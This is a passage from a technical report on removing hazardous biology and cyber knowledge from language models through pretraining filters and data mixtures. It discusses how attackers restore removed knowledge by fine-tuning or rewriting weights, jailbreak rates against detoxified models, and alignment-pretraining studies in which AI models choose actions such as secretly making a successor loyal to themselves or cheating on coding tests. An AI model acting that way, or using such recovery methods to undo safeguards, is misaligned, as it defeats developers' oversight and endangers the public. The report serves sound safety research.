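The documents may also lack the answers to the test questions. The WMDP developers supply a collection of papers with their test, and researchers often assume that the answers come from it. *SHRED* (2026) searched this collection for distinctive words from the correct answers. It found at least one such word for 93 percent of the biology questions but only 46 percent of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. A mixture could therefore make a model much worse at predicting these documents while hardly changing its answers on the test.

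Extreme values of either loss can also be misleading. Glarou and Jaggi compared two ways, besides filtering, of suppressing medical knowledge in models with 521 million parameters. One was RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of a subject, and the other was their own method, which periodically trains the model *against* medical text during pretraining. Both raised the loss on medical answers by about 5, but undoing RMU took 0.16 million tokens of fine-tuning, while undoing their method took 1.58 million. A mixture optimizer could not exploit the loss in quite this way, because mixture weights cannot be negative, but the result shows that two models with the same loss can differ in how much suppressed knowledge a little fine-tuning would recover.

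### Recovery cost

To measure recovery cost, a researcher acts as an attacker who has the model's weights and some relevant text, and fine-tunes the model until it reaches a threshold. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned on PubMed articles and set the threshold at the PubMed loss of an unfiltered model of the same size. They tested the model after every step of 40,960 tokens, for up to 100 steps. For each model, they searched over learning rates and used the one that reached the threshold soonest, because a badly tuned attack makes a model look safer than it is. Attacks were slower when they used a different optimizer from the one used in pretraining.

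EleutherAI's researchers instead fixed the amount of fine-tuning and measured the score afterward. In four separate attacks, they trained each model on 305 million tokens of papers related to biological threats. Their filtered models were still resistant after this training, whereas filtering in *DETER* lost its effect on PubMed loss within 0.13 million tokens. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models, subjects and thresholds all differ. The amount of fine-tuning needed for recovery means little without the threshold used to define recovery. The *DETER* result on medical answers suggests setting that threshold by answers to questions rather than by document loss.

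The kind of data an attacker fine-tunes on matters as much as the amount. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that attacks on unlearned models were strongest when the fine-tuning data included the forgotten examples, and that indirect substitutes recovered far less. With enough passes over the data, fine-tuning restored the knowledge regardless of the unlearning method. A developer who tests only with less effective data will overestimate how hard the knowledge is to recover.

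Hazardous knowledge can also be hard to recover because the model is broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran the same attack on 11 versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. Some of the versions that recovered little could not relearn dangerous biology because they had lost most of their general ability. Evaluations therefore need to test general ability as well as recovery.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues raised a more fundamental objection in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026). They rewrote the weights of EleutherAI's models in mathematically equivalent forms, which requires almost no computing and leaves every answer unchanged but alters how quickly fine-tuning works. After a short attack, the rewritten filtered model got 69.3 percent of the fine-tuning questions right, against 68.9 percent for the original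 unfiltered model. When they rewrote the unfiltered model instead, it became slower to recover than the original filtered one. They conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance once the form of the weights is taken into account.

That conclusion seems too strong for the evidence. Their attack ran for 293 steps, compared with 10,000 in EleutherAI's, so it mostly tests how quickly recovery begins. On questions left out of the fine-tuning, the rewritten filtered model scored 54 percent and the unfiltered model 60 percent, although with three runs each this gap could be chance. Still, the result shows that testing one attack on one form of the weights can rank two models wrongly. A developer should try several such attacks and record the least compute any of them needs to recover the knowledge.

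That makes it impractical to score every proxy in a swarm by how much training it takes to recover hazardous knowledge. Ten attacks as long as EleutherAI's would process about 3 billion tokens, as many as each proxy in *Olmix* trains on, so attacking every proxy would roughly double the swarm's compute. The short attacks in *DETER* take far less compute, but when filtered models recover in about three steps, the score is too coarse to rank similar mixtures. Proxies below the threshold for learning dangerous facts have none to recover.

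For finalists, though, attacks add little to the compute required. EleutherAI needed about 15,600 GPU-hours to pretrain each model, and one attack took 17 hours on two GPUs, so even ten attacks would add only about 2 percent.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that the field has no standard version of this test. Some researchers count tokens, while others count steps, compute or effort, and testing every combination of settings would take too much computing. They also warn that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Good data may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker. EleutherAI's researchers cite a cost of more than $200,000 to create the WMDP questions and documents, which are only harmless approximations of hazardous knowledge.

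### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

All four scores measure what a model has stored, not how well it can use a document included in its prompt. EleutherAI built a test of that ability from 1,000 abstracts of biology papers. A language model wrote one question per abstract. It was instructed to write questions that an expert could answer without help and that a nonexpert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Each question has a closed-book version and an open-book version, which includes the abstract. The filtered models succeeded on the open-book version, which is the limit on early removal described at the start of this report.

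The open-book test is deliberately easy because the prompt contains the answer. Real misuse would involve finding the right papers, noticing which ones are wrong and combining several of them. Human experts are better than nonexperts at searching for answers in their field, and the same could be true of models. But Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether a large model without knowledge of a subject does worse at complex tasks with search tools than a model with that knowledge. Removing knowledge would protect against more than closed-book questions if it also made models worse at searching. Otherwise, it would mainly protect information that is hard to find.

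An optimizer shouldn't try to lower the open-book score, because answering from a supplied text is ordinary reading comprehension, and a mixture that damaged it would make the model worse at nearly everything. The score is more useful as a warning of how much risk remains for other safeguards to address.

### Neighboring knowledge

Filtering can severely damage knowledge close to the target without much change in general scores. In *DETER*, filtering medicine out of the 113-million-parameter model's data raised its loss by 0.03 on general questions and by 0.49 on biology questions. Compared with the unfiltered model, one variant of the suppression method gave a loss that was 0.01 lower on general web text but 25.6 higher on biology abstracts. The web text came from pages that had passed the medical filter, so it contained little that was close to medicine.

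EleutherAI's researchers split MMLU, the broad academic test, into 53 subjects far from the target and two in high-school and college biology. They left out virology and medical genetics because those overlap too much with WMDP. This avoids counting the same knowledge as both harmful and useful, but it leaves out the subjects closest to the target, where an optimizer is most likely to reduce performance. The two biology subjects have only 454 questions between them. At 50 percent accuracy, the standard error is 2.3 points, so a moderate loss could go unnoticed.

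Continuous scores, such as loss, help here too. Glarou and Jaggi measured loss on abstracts from bioRxiv, an archive of biology papers, and separated eight subjects close to medicine, such as immunology and microbiology, from 18 others. Their method reduced performance more on the subjects close to medicine at every model size. A developer targeting biological-weapons knowledge would want experts to write harmless questions in virology, immunology and microbiology.

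### A proposed suite of tests

The following suite is a proposal that no study has tried as a whole. It combines the methods above with the previous section's design of many small proxies and a few larger models.

| Stage | Hazard scores | Scores to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Every proxy in the swarm | Task loss on short-answer questions; corpus loss as a diagnostic only | General tasks; task loss in each neighboring subject |
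| Larger runs, with a few billion parameters | Task loss and margin; completion format; stricter multiple-choice subset | The same |
| Three or four finalists | All of the above; recovery cost; open-book test | The same, before and after each attack |
| The chosen mixture | Held-out questions, used once | Held-out questions in neighboring subjects |

The larger runs should include one model trained on the usual mixture and one trained without any of the suspicious domains. If the two models get similar scores, the test cannot detect the hazard at that size, and the developer needs bigger models or better questions. If the scores differ, the second model's score can set the hazard floor. A trial run with medicine as the target would show whether the whole procedure works on a subject that smaller models can learn.

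Attacks on finalists should use at least two kinds of data, such as papers close to the target and ordinary biology, with several learning rates and more than one form of the weights. Resistance to recovery is the smallest number of tokens that brings the model's answers up to the level of a model trained on the usual mixture. A finalist that has also lost general ability should not get credit for high resistance.

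The held-out questions guard against choosing a mixture that scored low by luck. If 20 models guess at random on the 868 questions of the stricter WMDP subset, the lowest score will on average be about 2.7 points below chance. An optimizer compares many more than 20 mixtures. AI agents that run the search themselves may also find flaws in a test that a fixed formula would not find.

The held-out set should also come from a different source. EleutherAI's researchers used the WMDP papers to build their list of suspicious terms, write the open-book questions and supply the text for their attacks. This was reasonable for a first study, but a gap in those papers would affect both the filter and several of the tests. A developer could ask a separate group of experts to write new questions, including some on topics the first set leaves out, and withhold the questions from anyone who draws the domains,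 trains the classifier or tunes the optimizer. If the chosen mixture fails and the developer adjusts it in response, the questions have influenced the choice of mixture, so the next candidate needs new ones.

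## Pretraining experiments that removed knowledge

Several groups have pretrained models without some area of knowledge and measured what else the models lost. None used a mixture optimizer, but each filtered model is one point on the trade-off that an optimizer would search, between a hazard score and general or neighboring knowledge. The results suggest that careful removal can take out a lot of the targeted knowledge with little loss of general knowledge. The results are less encouraging for removal by domain weights alone.

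### Document filters for weapons knowledge

EleutherAI's researchers used a two-step filter. A language model first listed the scientific terms in about 15,000 papers related to biological threats, and the filter flagged any document with at least two of these terms. This flagged 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A small classifier then scored the flagged documents, and the filter kept a flagged document only if the classifier gave it a probability of about 1 percent or less of being threat-related. With a threshold of 50 percent instead, the filter removed only 0.9 percent of documents. Building and running the filter took less than 1 percent of the compute for training a model.

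Pretraining consisted of 500 billion tokens of web text and then a final stage of 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional text. The researchers could use the term list alone or the list plus the classifier in each stage, which gave four filtered models to compare with the unfiltered one. The hazard score below is accuracy on the WMDP biology questions in the completion format, where guessing gets 25 percent:

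| Main stage | Final stage | Hazard score | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| List | List | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| List | List and classifier | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| List and classifier | List | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

With 1,076 questions, luck can move a score by about 1.3 points, so all four filtered models are roughly at chance and this hazard score can't be used to rank them. An optimizer would have to choose among them by general performance. Accuracy on MMLU, the broad academic test, fell by about 1.7 points when the final stage was filtered with the list alone, and by 0.1 to 1.0 points when the classifier was used along with the list. The final stage contains a tenth of the tokens, so a developer should probably optimize that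 stage's mixture separately. The high average in the third row comes almost entirely from one test, on predicting the last word of a passage, so the average is weak evidence that filtering improved the model.

For the model in the third row, the researchers also replaced the documents that the filter removed from the final stage. They used documents that contained the listed terms but that the classifier had approved, which kept the amount of scientific text about the same. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the swap in the worked example, where ordinary biology replaced virology methods. MMLU accuracy was almost the same as without filtering. But the filter for this model also removed fewer harmless documents than the list alone did, so the comparison doesn't show how much the replacement contributed.

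The researchers also tried to reduce the hazard by adding data. They had a language model rewrite the threat-related papers with false content, and mixed the results into the final stage. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' hazard scores. The researchers suspect that the biology-like text helped the models guess. A mixer that gives weight to such false papers could therefore raise hazard scores.

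The filtered models resisted long fine-tuning on threat-related papers, and fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either. The same text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful material. Circuit breaking did stop models from using dangerous abstracts in the prompt, which filtering could not. No model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the documents.

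Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found a smaller effect. They trained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, and drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both had the same number of examples. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. That looks like a drop of less than a tenth, but a model that knows nothing gets 25 percent, so only the part above 25 reflects knowledge:

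(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

Each accuracy has a margin of 0.4 points. If those margins are standard errors, the cut could plausibly be between 22 and 44 percent. The unfiltered model also had little knowledge to remove, so an optimizer could lower accuracy by only 8.7 points at most.

On the same scale, EleutherAI's filters removed 35 to 50 percent of the knowledge measured by the stricter multiple-choice subset and at least 84 percent of that measured in the completion format. The test format therefore affected the result more than the choice among the four filters did. Anthropic also used multiple choice, so the two groups' results are closer than they first seem.

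Anthropic's researchers varied the filter's threshold and plotted the relative hazard score against each measure of usefulness, a manual version of the trade-off frontier an optimizer would compute. At the threshold they chose, they found no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or harmless chemistry and biology. They did not test how easily fine-tuning would restore the removed knowledge.

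### Tokens, documents and domains

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* has the comparison most relevant to mixing, between filtering whole documents and filtering individual tokens. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters with medicine filtered out as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. The token filter either just stops the model from learning to predict medical tokens or also hides those tokens by replacing them with a blank marker.

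They express the effect as a compute slowdown, which is the filtered model's compute divided by the estimated compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text. For the largest models, document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30×, and hiding medical tokens caused one of more than 7000×.

Compute grows with the square of model size when developers scale the data along with the model. A 30× slowdown therefore means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A 7000× slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 21 million parameters, which is smaller than any model in the series, so the 7000× figure probably depends on extending a trend line.

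The gap was much smaller on exams. Models trained with either kind of filtering scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, although the token-filtered model did worse on one set and on the medical parts of MMLU. A more than 200-fold difference in compute slowdown may therefore correspond to a modest difference in what a model can answer.

Filtering by token matters because unwanted knowledge turns up in unrelated documents. One example in the study is an article about hydroponic farming that mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in passing. A token filter can remove the mention and keep the rest of the article, whereas a document filter must keep or drop the whole thing. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents.

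A mixer that works only with ordinary topics is even coarser than the document filter and would probably do worse. It could still be useful on top of a token filter. Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models with different filtering thresholds, removing between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. For any given loss on medical text, the token filter harmed performance on biology less than the document filter did. Each threshold applied to the whole corpus, but an optimizer could choose a separate one for each domain, stricter for scientific papers than for farming news. This would add no more variables than choosing domain weights does.

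The advantage in neighboring knowledge is less clear in later results. Glarou and Jaggi trained models with 1 billion parameters using both methods. Document filtering raised the loss on medical answers by 1.27 and on biology answers by 0.44. Token filtering raised them by 3.04 and 1.01, so the increase in biology loss grew almost in proportion to the increase in medical loss. They compared only one setting of each filter at this size, so the results don't rule out a better trade-off at equal strength.

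Even a small increase in labeling errors also made filtering much less effective when Rathi and Radford flipped token labels at random. Lowering the threshold for removal can compensate, because it removes nearly all the medical text along with much harmless text, and a large model can learn the harmless material from what remains. But lower thresholds also worsened performance across the board. An optimizer would have to balance these effects, and it would need proxy models of several sizes because the best threshold depends on model size.

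Document filtering made it harder to teach a model which questions to refuse, a side effect that general benchmarks would not reveal. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions but answer others. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Models trained with token filters learned the distinction about as well as the unfiltered model, or better. A mixture with no text from a dangerous domain resembles the filtered documents, so a developer should check that the chosen model can still learn when to refuse.

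### Removing whole domains

Two experiments gave entire categories zero weight. The first, *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and filtered the articles using topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. The weak filter removed the biology articles, which held 3.7 percent of the tokens. The strict filter also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. All the models trained for the same number of steps.

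The strict filter raised the loss on biology further, but it also did more damage to the three related subjects. Both filters slightly lowered the loss on culture, geography and history, because the freed training steps went to those subjects. An optimizer that protected only general knowledge would therefore incur no penalty for removing all four subjects.

With the weak filter, fine-tuning on 85 million tokens of biology brought the loss on biology back to the unfiltered model's level. With the strict filter, which removed three more subjects, this took 92 million tokens, only about 8 percent more. The biology articles contain about 137 million tokens, so in both cases the attacker needed more than half as much biology as the filter had removed. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models recovered their loss on medical papers after about a thousandth as much data. Much of that recovery probably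 came from adapting to the papers' style, whereas Wikipedia's biology articles are written in much the same style as the rest of Wikipedia.

The second experiment used proteins instead of text. Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences roughly as ordinary language models learn from words, and researchers use them to predict, for example, the effects of mutations. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They removed nested groups of viral proteins from the training data, ranging from only those of human-infecting viruses to those of all viruses and their close relatives.

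Domain weights suit protein data unusually well because biologists have already sorted proteins by virus. For a 650-million-parameter model, removing the proteins of human-infecting viruses cut the data by 0.11 percent and raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102. Removing all viral proteins and their relatives cut the data by 4.8 percent and raised that loss by 0.161. The broader filter removed about 42 times as much data but raised the loss only 1.6 times as much. The loss on other proteins changed by less than 0.01 with either filter.

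Narrow removal worked well here partly because knowledge hardly carried over between virus families. When the researchers removed some families, the 650-million-parameter model performed about as well on most of the others. The result also depends heavily on one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models predicted best and which dominate the human-infecting group. Retroviruses accounted for about 78 percent of the added loss in a 3-billion-parameter model trained without viral proteins.

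The effect of filtering grew with model size, as it did in Rathi and Radford's experiments. Maiwald and colleagues tested how well each model's ranking of the effects of mutations in viral proteins correlated with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. The filtered models therefore improved with size but fell further behind the unfiltered ones. This is another reason to set a hazard limit relative to the usual mixture instead of a fixed limit.

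Filtering gave little protection against fine-tuning. Restoring the largest model's performance took 12 to 20 GPU-hours, or at most about $80, and most of the removed sequences are public. The larger models took more compute to restore. But in the 650-million-parameter model, restoring performance on especially dangerous pathogens took about a third of the compute needed for bacterial and unclassified viruses. The average compute needed for recovery can hide such differences, so a developer should measure it separately for the most dangerous material.

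### Methods that no mixture can reproduce

Some researchers have changed what a model does with each kind of text during pretraining, as well as how often it sees that text.

Shilov and colleagues compared their two filters with a method called selective gradient masking, which stores the unwanted knowledge in a small part of the network and then deletes that part. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other internal units for biology. The training then treated three groups of text differently:

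1. Text labeled as biology could change only the reserved part.
2. A tenth of the remaining text trained the model with the reserved part switched off, so that the rest of the network learned to work alone.
3. All other text trained the whole network normally.

After training, the researchers set the reserved part of the model to zero. At any given loss on general text, this masked model was worse at biology than the models trained with either filter. Recovering the biology knowledge took 92 million tokens, the same as with the strict filter, but the masked model kept more knowledge of medicine and chemistry. Masking required about 5 to 6 percent more compute to reach the same general performance.

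The method's main advantage is its tolerance of labeling errors. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove their knowledge of Spanish. They left 20 percent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. The finished model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Once the reserved part of the network had started to specialize in Spanish, it seems to have absorbed most of the unlabeled Spanish too. A model trained with a filter or a mixture would have learned from all 144 million tokens. This is a serious disadvantage for a mixer, which can't keep the network from learning dangerous text that the classifier puts in a harmless domain.

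Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several kinds of knowledge at once. They gave an 800-million-parameter model a small removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. Together these subjects made up about 1 percent of the data. Text on a subject always trained its module but only sometimes trained the rest of the network. A developer can then give most users the model without any modules and give a virologist the version with the virology module.

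The results closely matched those from models trained on filtered data. In compute-optimal models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models again widened with size on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others. However, the researchers tested recovery with only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning. They expect an attacker with much more data to recover some of the knowledge.

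Modules could also help an optimizer, though nobody seems to have tried this. A model with four modules can run in 16 versions, one for each combination of subjects. If each version behaves like a model trained without the missing subjects, a single training run could show how each subject affects the hazard score and the scores to protect. Measuring hazards would then take much less compute at the larger model sizes needed when small proxies have too little knowledge. The run would only show the effect of including or removing a subject, not the effect of halving its weight.

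Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, gives dangerous text what amounts to a negative weight. They first filtered out the most medical documents, which made up 20 percent of the tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model *worse* at predicting a sample of the most medical ones. The table gives each model's recovery cost, in millions of tokens of medical papers:

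| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering plus suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression raised the number of tokens needed to recover the removed knowledge about 20-fold over filtering alone, to 2.09 million. That is still only about 0.01 percent of the model's pretraining tokens. Suppression also raised the loss on medical answers by 4.09, compared with 1.27 for filtering, and the loss on biology answers by 0.59, compared with 0.44. This is a much better trade-off than stricter filtering offered. After a longer attack, the suppressed model was no worse at medical questions than the token-filtered one.

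No mixture can produce this effect, because giving a domain zero weight does not push the model away from related knowledge it picks up elsewhere. An optimizer could tune suppression strength alongside the domain weights. Glarou and Jaggi found that stronger suppression helped at first but then added little resistance while general loss kept rising, so there is an optimum to find. This optimum also seems to change with model size, so choosing the strength using only small proxy models would be risky.

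### What removal costs in general performance

Filtering rarely hurt general scores in these experiments, but the models had plenty of other text to learn from. That may change as developers run short of text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied filtering when compute is plentiful and data are scarce. They compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, with five filtered versions. The filters were standard quality filters that kept between 2 and 50 percent of the text.

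Small models did better on filtered text, but once training had repeated the data enough times, models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample, ahead of all five filtered versions. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had randomly shuffled. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a model can still learn that France and Paris are connected if the two words appear in the same shuffled document.

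These filters removed at least half of the text, while a hazard filter might remove a few percent or less, so it should cause a far smaller loss. The researchers also estimate that the full 240-trillion-token archive would start to beat one of the filtered versions only at about 10³⁰ operations, over 30 million times the compute behind each of EleutherAI's models. Still, the result suggests that removing text harms general performance more as compute grows, so tests on proxies trained briefly on plentiful data may underestimate this harm.

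If a large model can learn from shuffled documents, it may also learn from the fragments of dangerous material that a filter misses. This is speculation, because Mohri and colleagues measured only general prediction and a few common benchmarks, but it is consistent with the evidence that larger models learn rarer facts.

### Developers' experience

In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided against pretraining filters as its defense against chemical and biological weapons. Removing only information directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect on what the models could do. Broader filtering had mixed results, and Wei thought making it work would probably require removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to matter less as models get better at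 doing their own research with tools. Anthropic preferred to screen a model's inputs and outputs with classifiers, which it can update when someone finds a new jailbreak.

This account gives no numbers, but it fits Anthropic's published experiment better than one might expect. Chen and colleagues' one-third cut is a good result if the goal is to reduce hazardous knowledge without harming other capabilities. Wei described a much stricter goal, a model that is unhelpful with weapons even when it has tools.

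Kyle O'Brien, one of the lead researchers on EleutherAI's study, welcomed the account but thought it left out too much to settle the matter. He asked how carefully Anthropic had built its filters, how much related knowledge the models lost, and whether the company had run full experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. He also asked whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones from the same field. He said that in his team's project, extra general biology data had made up for most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

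O'Brien's question about replacement is the strongest reason to try an optimizer here. Wei objects that narrow filters do too little and broad ones remove too much useful knowledge. An optimizer might find a mixture between the two by removing a moderately broad set of documents and adding the most useful harmless ones. Whether such a mixture exists depends on how much dangerous ability comes from ordinary biology. In the protein models, very little carried over from one virus family to another, but Anthropic's experience suggests that much more carries over in text.

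The two were also considering different kinds of models. O'Brien argued that filtering is much more valuable for open models, whose users can bypass any screening. For closed models such as Claude, he suggested training a general model on filtered data, then training a copy on the removed material for registered users such as biologists.

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss is the only one of these cases where a developer lowered domain weights for safety and reported a test of the result. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) write that OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biology, and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology datasets. To test whether the cut had worked, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained without the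 same cut. They trained both models not to refuse, so that refusals wouldn't hide their biology knowledge. The two performed similarly on biology tests.

Casper and colleagues cite this as a case where filtering was ineffective. Wallace and colleagues write more cautiously that filtering "did not lead to easy wins", which is closer to the evidence. The known difference between the two models' data is the halving of some biology datasets, not the filter for harmful content, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about filters. The models may also differ in size, architecture and other training data, any of which could hide a modest effect.

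As a test of mixing, the result roughly matches the theory. If a domain's contribution grows with the square root of its share, halving the share leaves 71 percent of the contribution. DoReMi cut biomedical text much more deeply, and its model was no worse at predicting such text. A developer who wants to reduce hazard through domain weights should therefore expect to set some of them to zero or nearly zero. A clean test would compare two models that differ only in those weights.

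## Pretraining experiments that changed behavior by adding data

The best weight for dangerous papers is usually zero or close to it, and a filter can set that without a search. When the goal is to change behavior, the best weight can lie anywhere between none and all, because some exposure to bad text may make a model easier to correct, and text about good conduct may help only up to a point. A mixture optimizer could therefore be more useful for behavior. But most of the experiments tried only one or two amounts of added data, and the effect often changes after post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

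### Toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. They varied 4chan's share of the training data from 0 to 25 percent in steps of five points, with two runs at each share. Up to 20 percent, more 4chan text made the pretrained models' output more toxic.

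The model trained with 10 percent 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model at first, but less toxic after the researchers tried to detoxify both. One of their methods, steering, finds the direction in a model's internal activations that separates toxic from harmless text, then pushes the activations toward the harmless side as the model writes. On Toxigen, a benchmark that scores the toxicity of outputs from 0 to 100, the 10 percent model scored 49.5 without steering and the clean model 41.4. With weak steering, the 10 percent model scored 16.3 and the clean model 36.3, at nearly the same prediction loss. Above 10 percent 4chan text, the steered scores rose again but stayed below the clean model's.

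Two standard post-training methods gave similar curves. One was supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, and the other was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Real Toxicity Prompts is a second benchmark of the same kind:

| 4chan share | Toxigen after fine-tuning | Toxigen after DPO | Real Toxicity Prompts after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
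| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

A parabola fitted to each column has its minimum at a share of 13 or 14 percent. Choosing that share improves the Toxigen score by about 12 points with DPO but by less than 2 with fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues explain the effect by how networks store concepts. A network has fewer internal dimensions than concepts, so concepts must share directions. In a toy model, concepts with little training data overlapped more with others. Steering against an overlapping direction damages unrelated abilities, and training on more toxic examples seems to reduce toxicity's overlap with other concepts. The evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker. With strong steering, an automated jailbreak succeeded on 38.5 percent of 200 prompts against the model trained with toxic data and 46 percent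 against the model trained only on clean data, a difference that could be due to chance.

An optimizer that scored proxy models straight after pretraining would set the weight of 4chan to zero, which is the wrong weight for every detoxified version. Each proxy would need post-training before it was tested. Li and colleagues say developers should find the right amount of toxic data by experiment, and call for working out the precise relationship between how often a feature appears in the data and how easily post-training can steer it. They added the toxic text to a constant amount of clean text. With a fixed training budget, toxic text would displace other text, and the best share might be lower.

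Bad examples may also do harm that appears only after later fine-tuning. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of misaligned examples in artificial pretraining data from 32.5 to 100 percent, then fine-tuned the models to misbehave in one narrow area and measured how often they misbehaved in others. On the easiest task the rate stayed between 15 and 18 percent, but on the hardest it rose from about 7 to 15 percent. Toxic pretraining text could still leave a model more vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning even when ordinary post-training easily suppresses the text's effects, a possibility Li and colleagues did not test.

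### Text about how AI systems behave

Pretraining data contains many texts about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model might learn from them how an AI is expected to act. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 550 billion tokens. They wrote 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions, one of which is misaligned (for example, secretly making a successor model loyal to the AI instead of its developers). For 2,671 of the questions, language models wrote thousands of documents in which an AI in a similar situation chooses the aligned or the misaligned action. These documents made up about 1 percent of the training tokens.

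The researchers also added the documents only in mid-training, the last 50 billion tokens, or only in an extra billion tokens at the very end. Both late versions used about 500 million tokens of documents, compared with 5.5 billion when they were present throughout. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, before and after identical post-training with fine-tuning and DPO:

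| Change to the data | When | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Text about AI filtered out | Throughout | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Misaligned AI added | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misaligned AI added | Mid-training | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Misaligned AI added | Last billion tokens | 73.5% | 45.7% |
| Aligned AI added | Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Aligned AI added | Mid-training | 6.0% | 24.2% |
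| Aligned AI added | Last billion tokens | 0.9% | 15.2% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The improvement extended to the 1,503 questions without matching documents, where the rate before post-training fell from 40 to 6 percent. That rate stayed at 40 percent when documents about misaligned AI were present throughout.

Post-training again reversed part of the ranking. The model trained on data about misaligned AI throughout ended up better than the unchanged model, much as Li and colleagues would predict, while the two trained on it late ended up worse. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so this reversal may not be reliable.

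The treatment also lowered average accuracy on seven general benchmarks from 49 percent to between 45 and 47 percent, a drop that a developer with a strict limit on lost general performance might not accept. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, trained without these added documents, chose the misaligned action 15.2 percent of the time on the same questions. Better ordinary training can apparently achieve a similar score, so it is unclear how much the documents would help in a stronger training pipeline.

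The study tested only one amount of added text at each stage. The rates usually approached their final values early in mid-training, which suggests that less text would have been enough. Fictional stories with admirable AI characters had much less effect than documents written for the test situations, even though both made up similar shares of the mid-training data.

### How far the effect reaches

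OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, repeated the experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy trained on 340 million tokens of the documents about aligned AI, another trained on the same number of tokens about misaligned AI, and a third skipped this step. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on math, code and reasoning tasks, without safety training.

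In both studies, the model trained on aligned documents scored best on the multiple-choice questions and the one trained on misaligned documents scored worst, though OpenAI found smaller gaps. The studies' results differ on tests that resemble the documents less. On most of OpenAI's seven sets of chat tests, which included conversations chosen to elicit deception, these two models scored about the same. The model trained on *misaligned* documents did better on one set and the model trained on aligned documents on another. On tests where the model acted as an agent, such as coding problems it could pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

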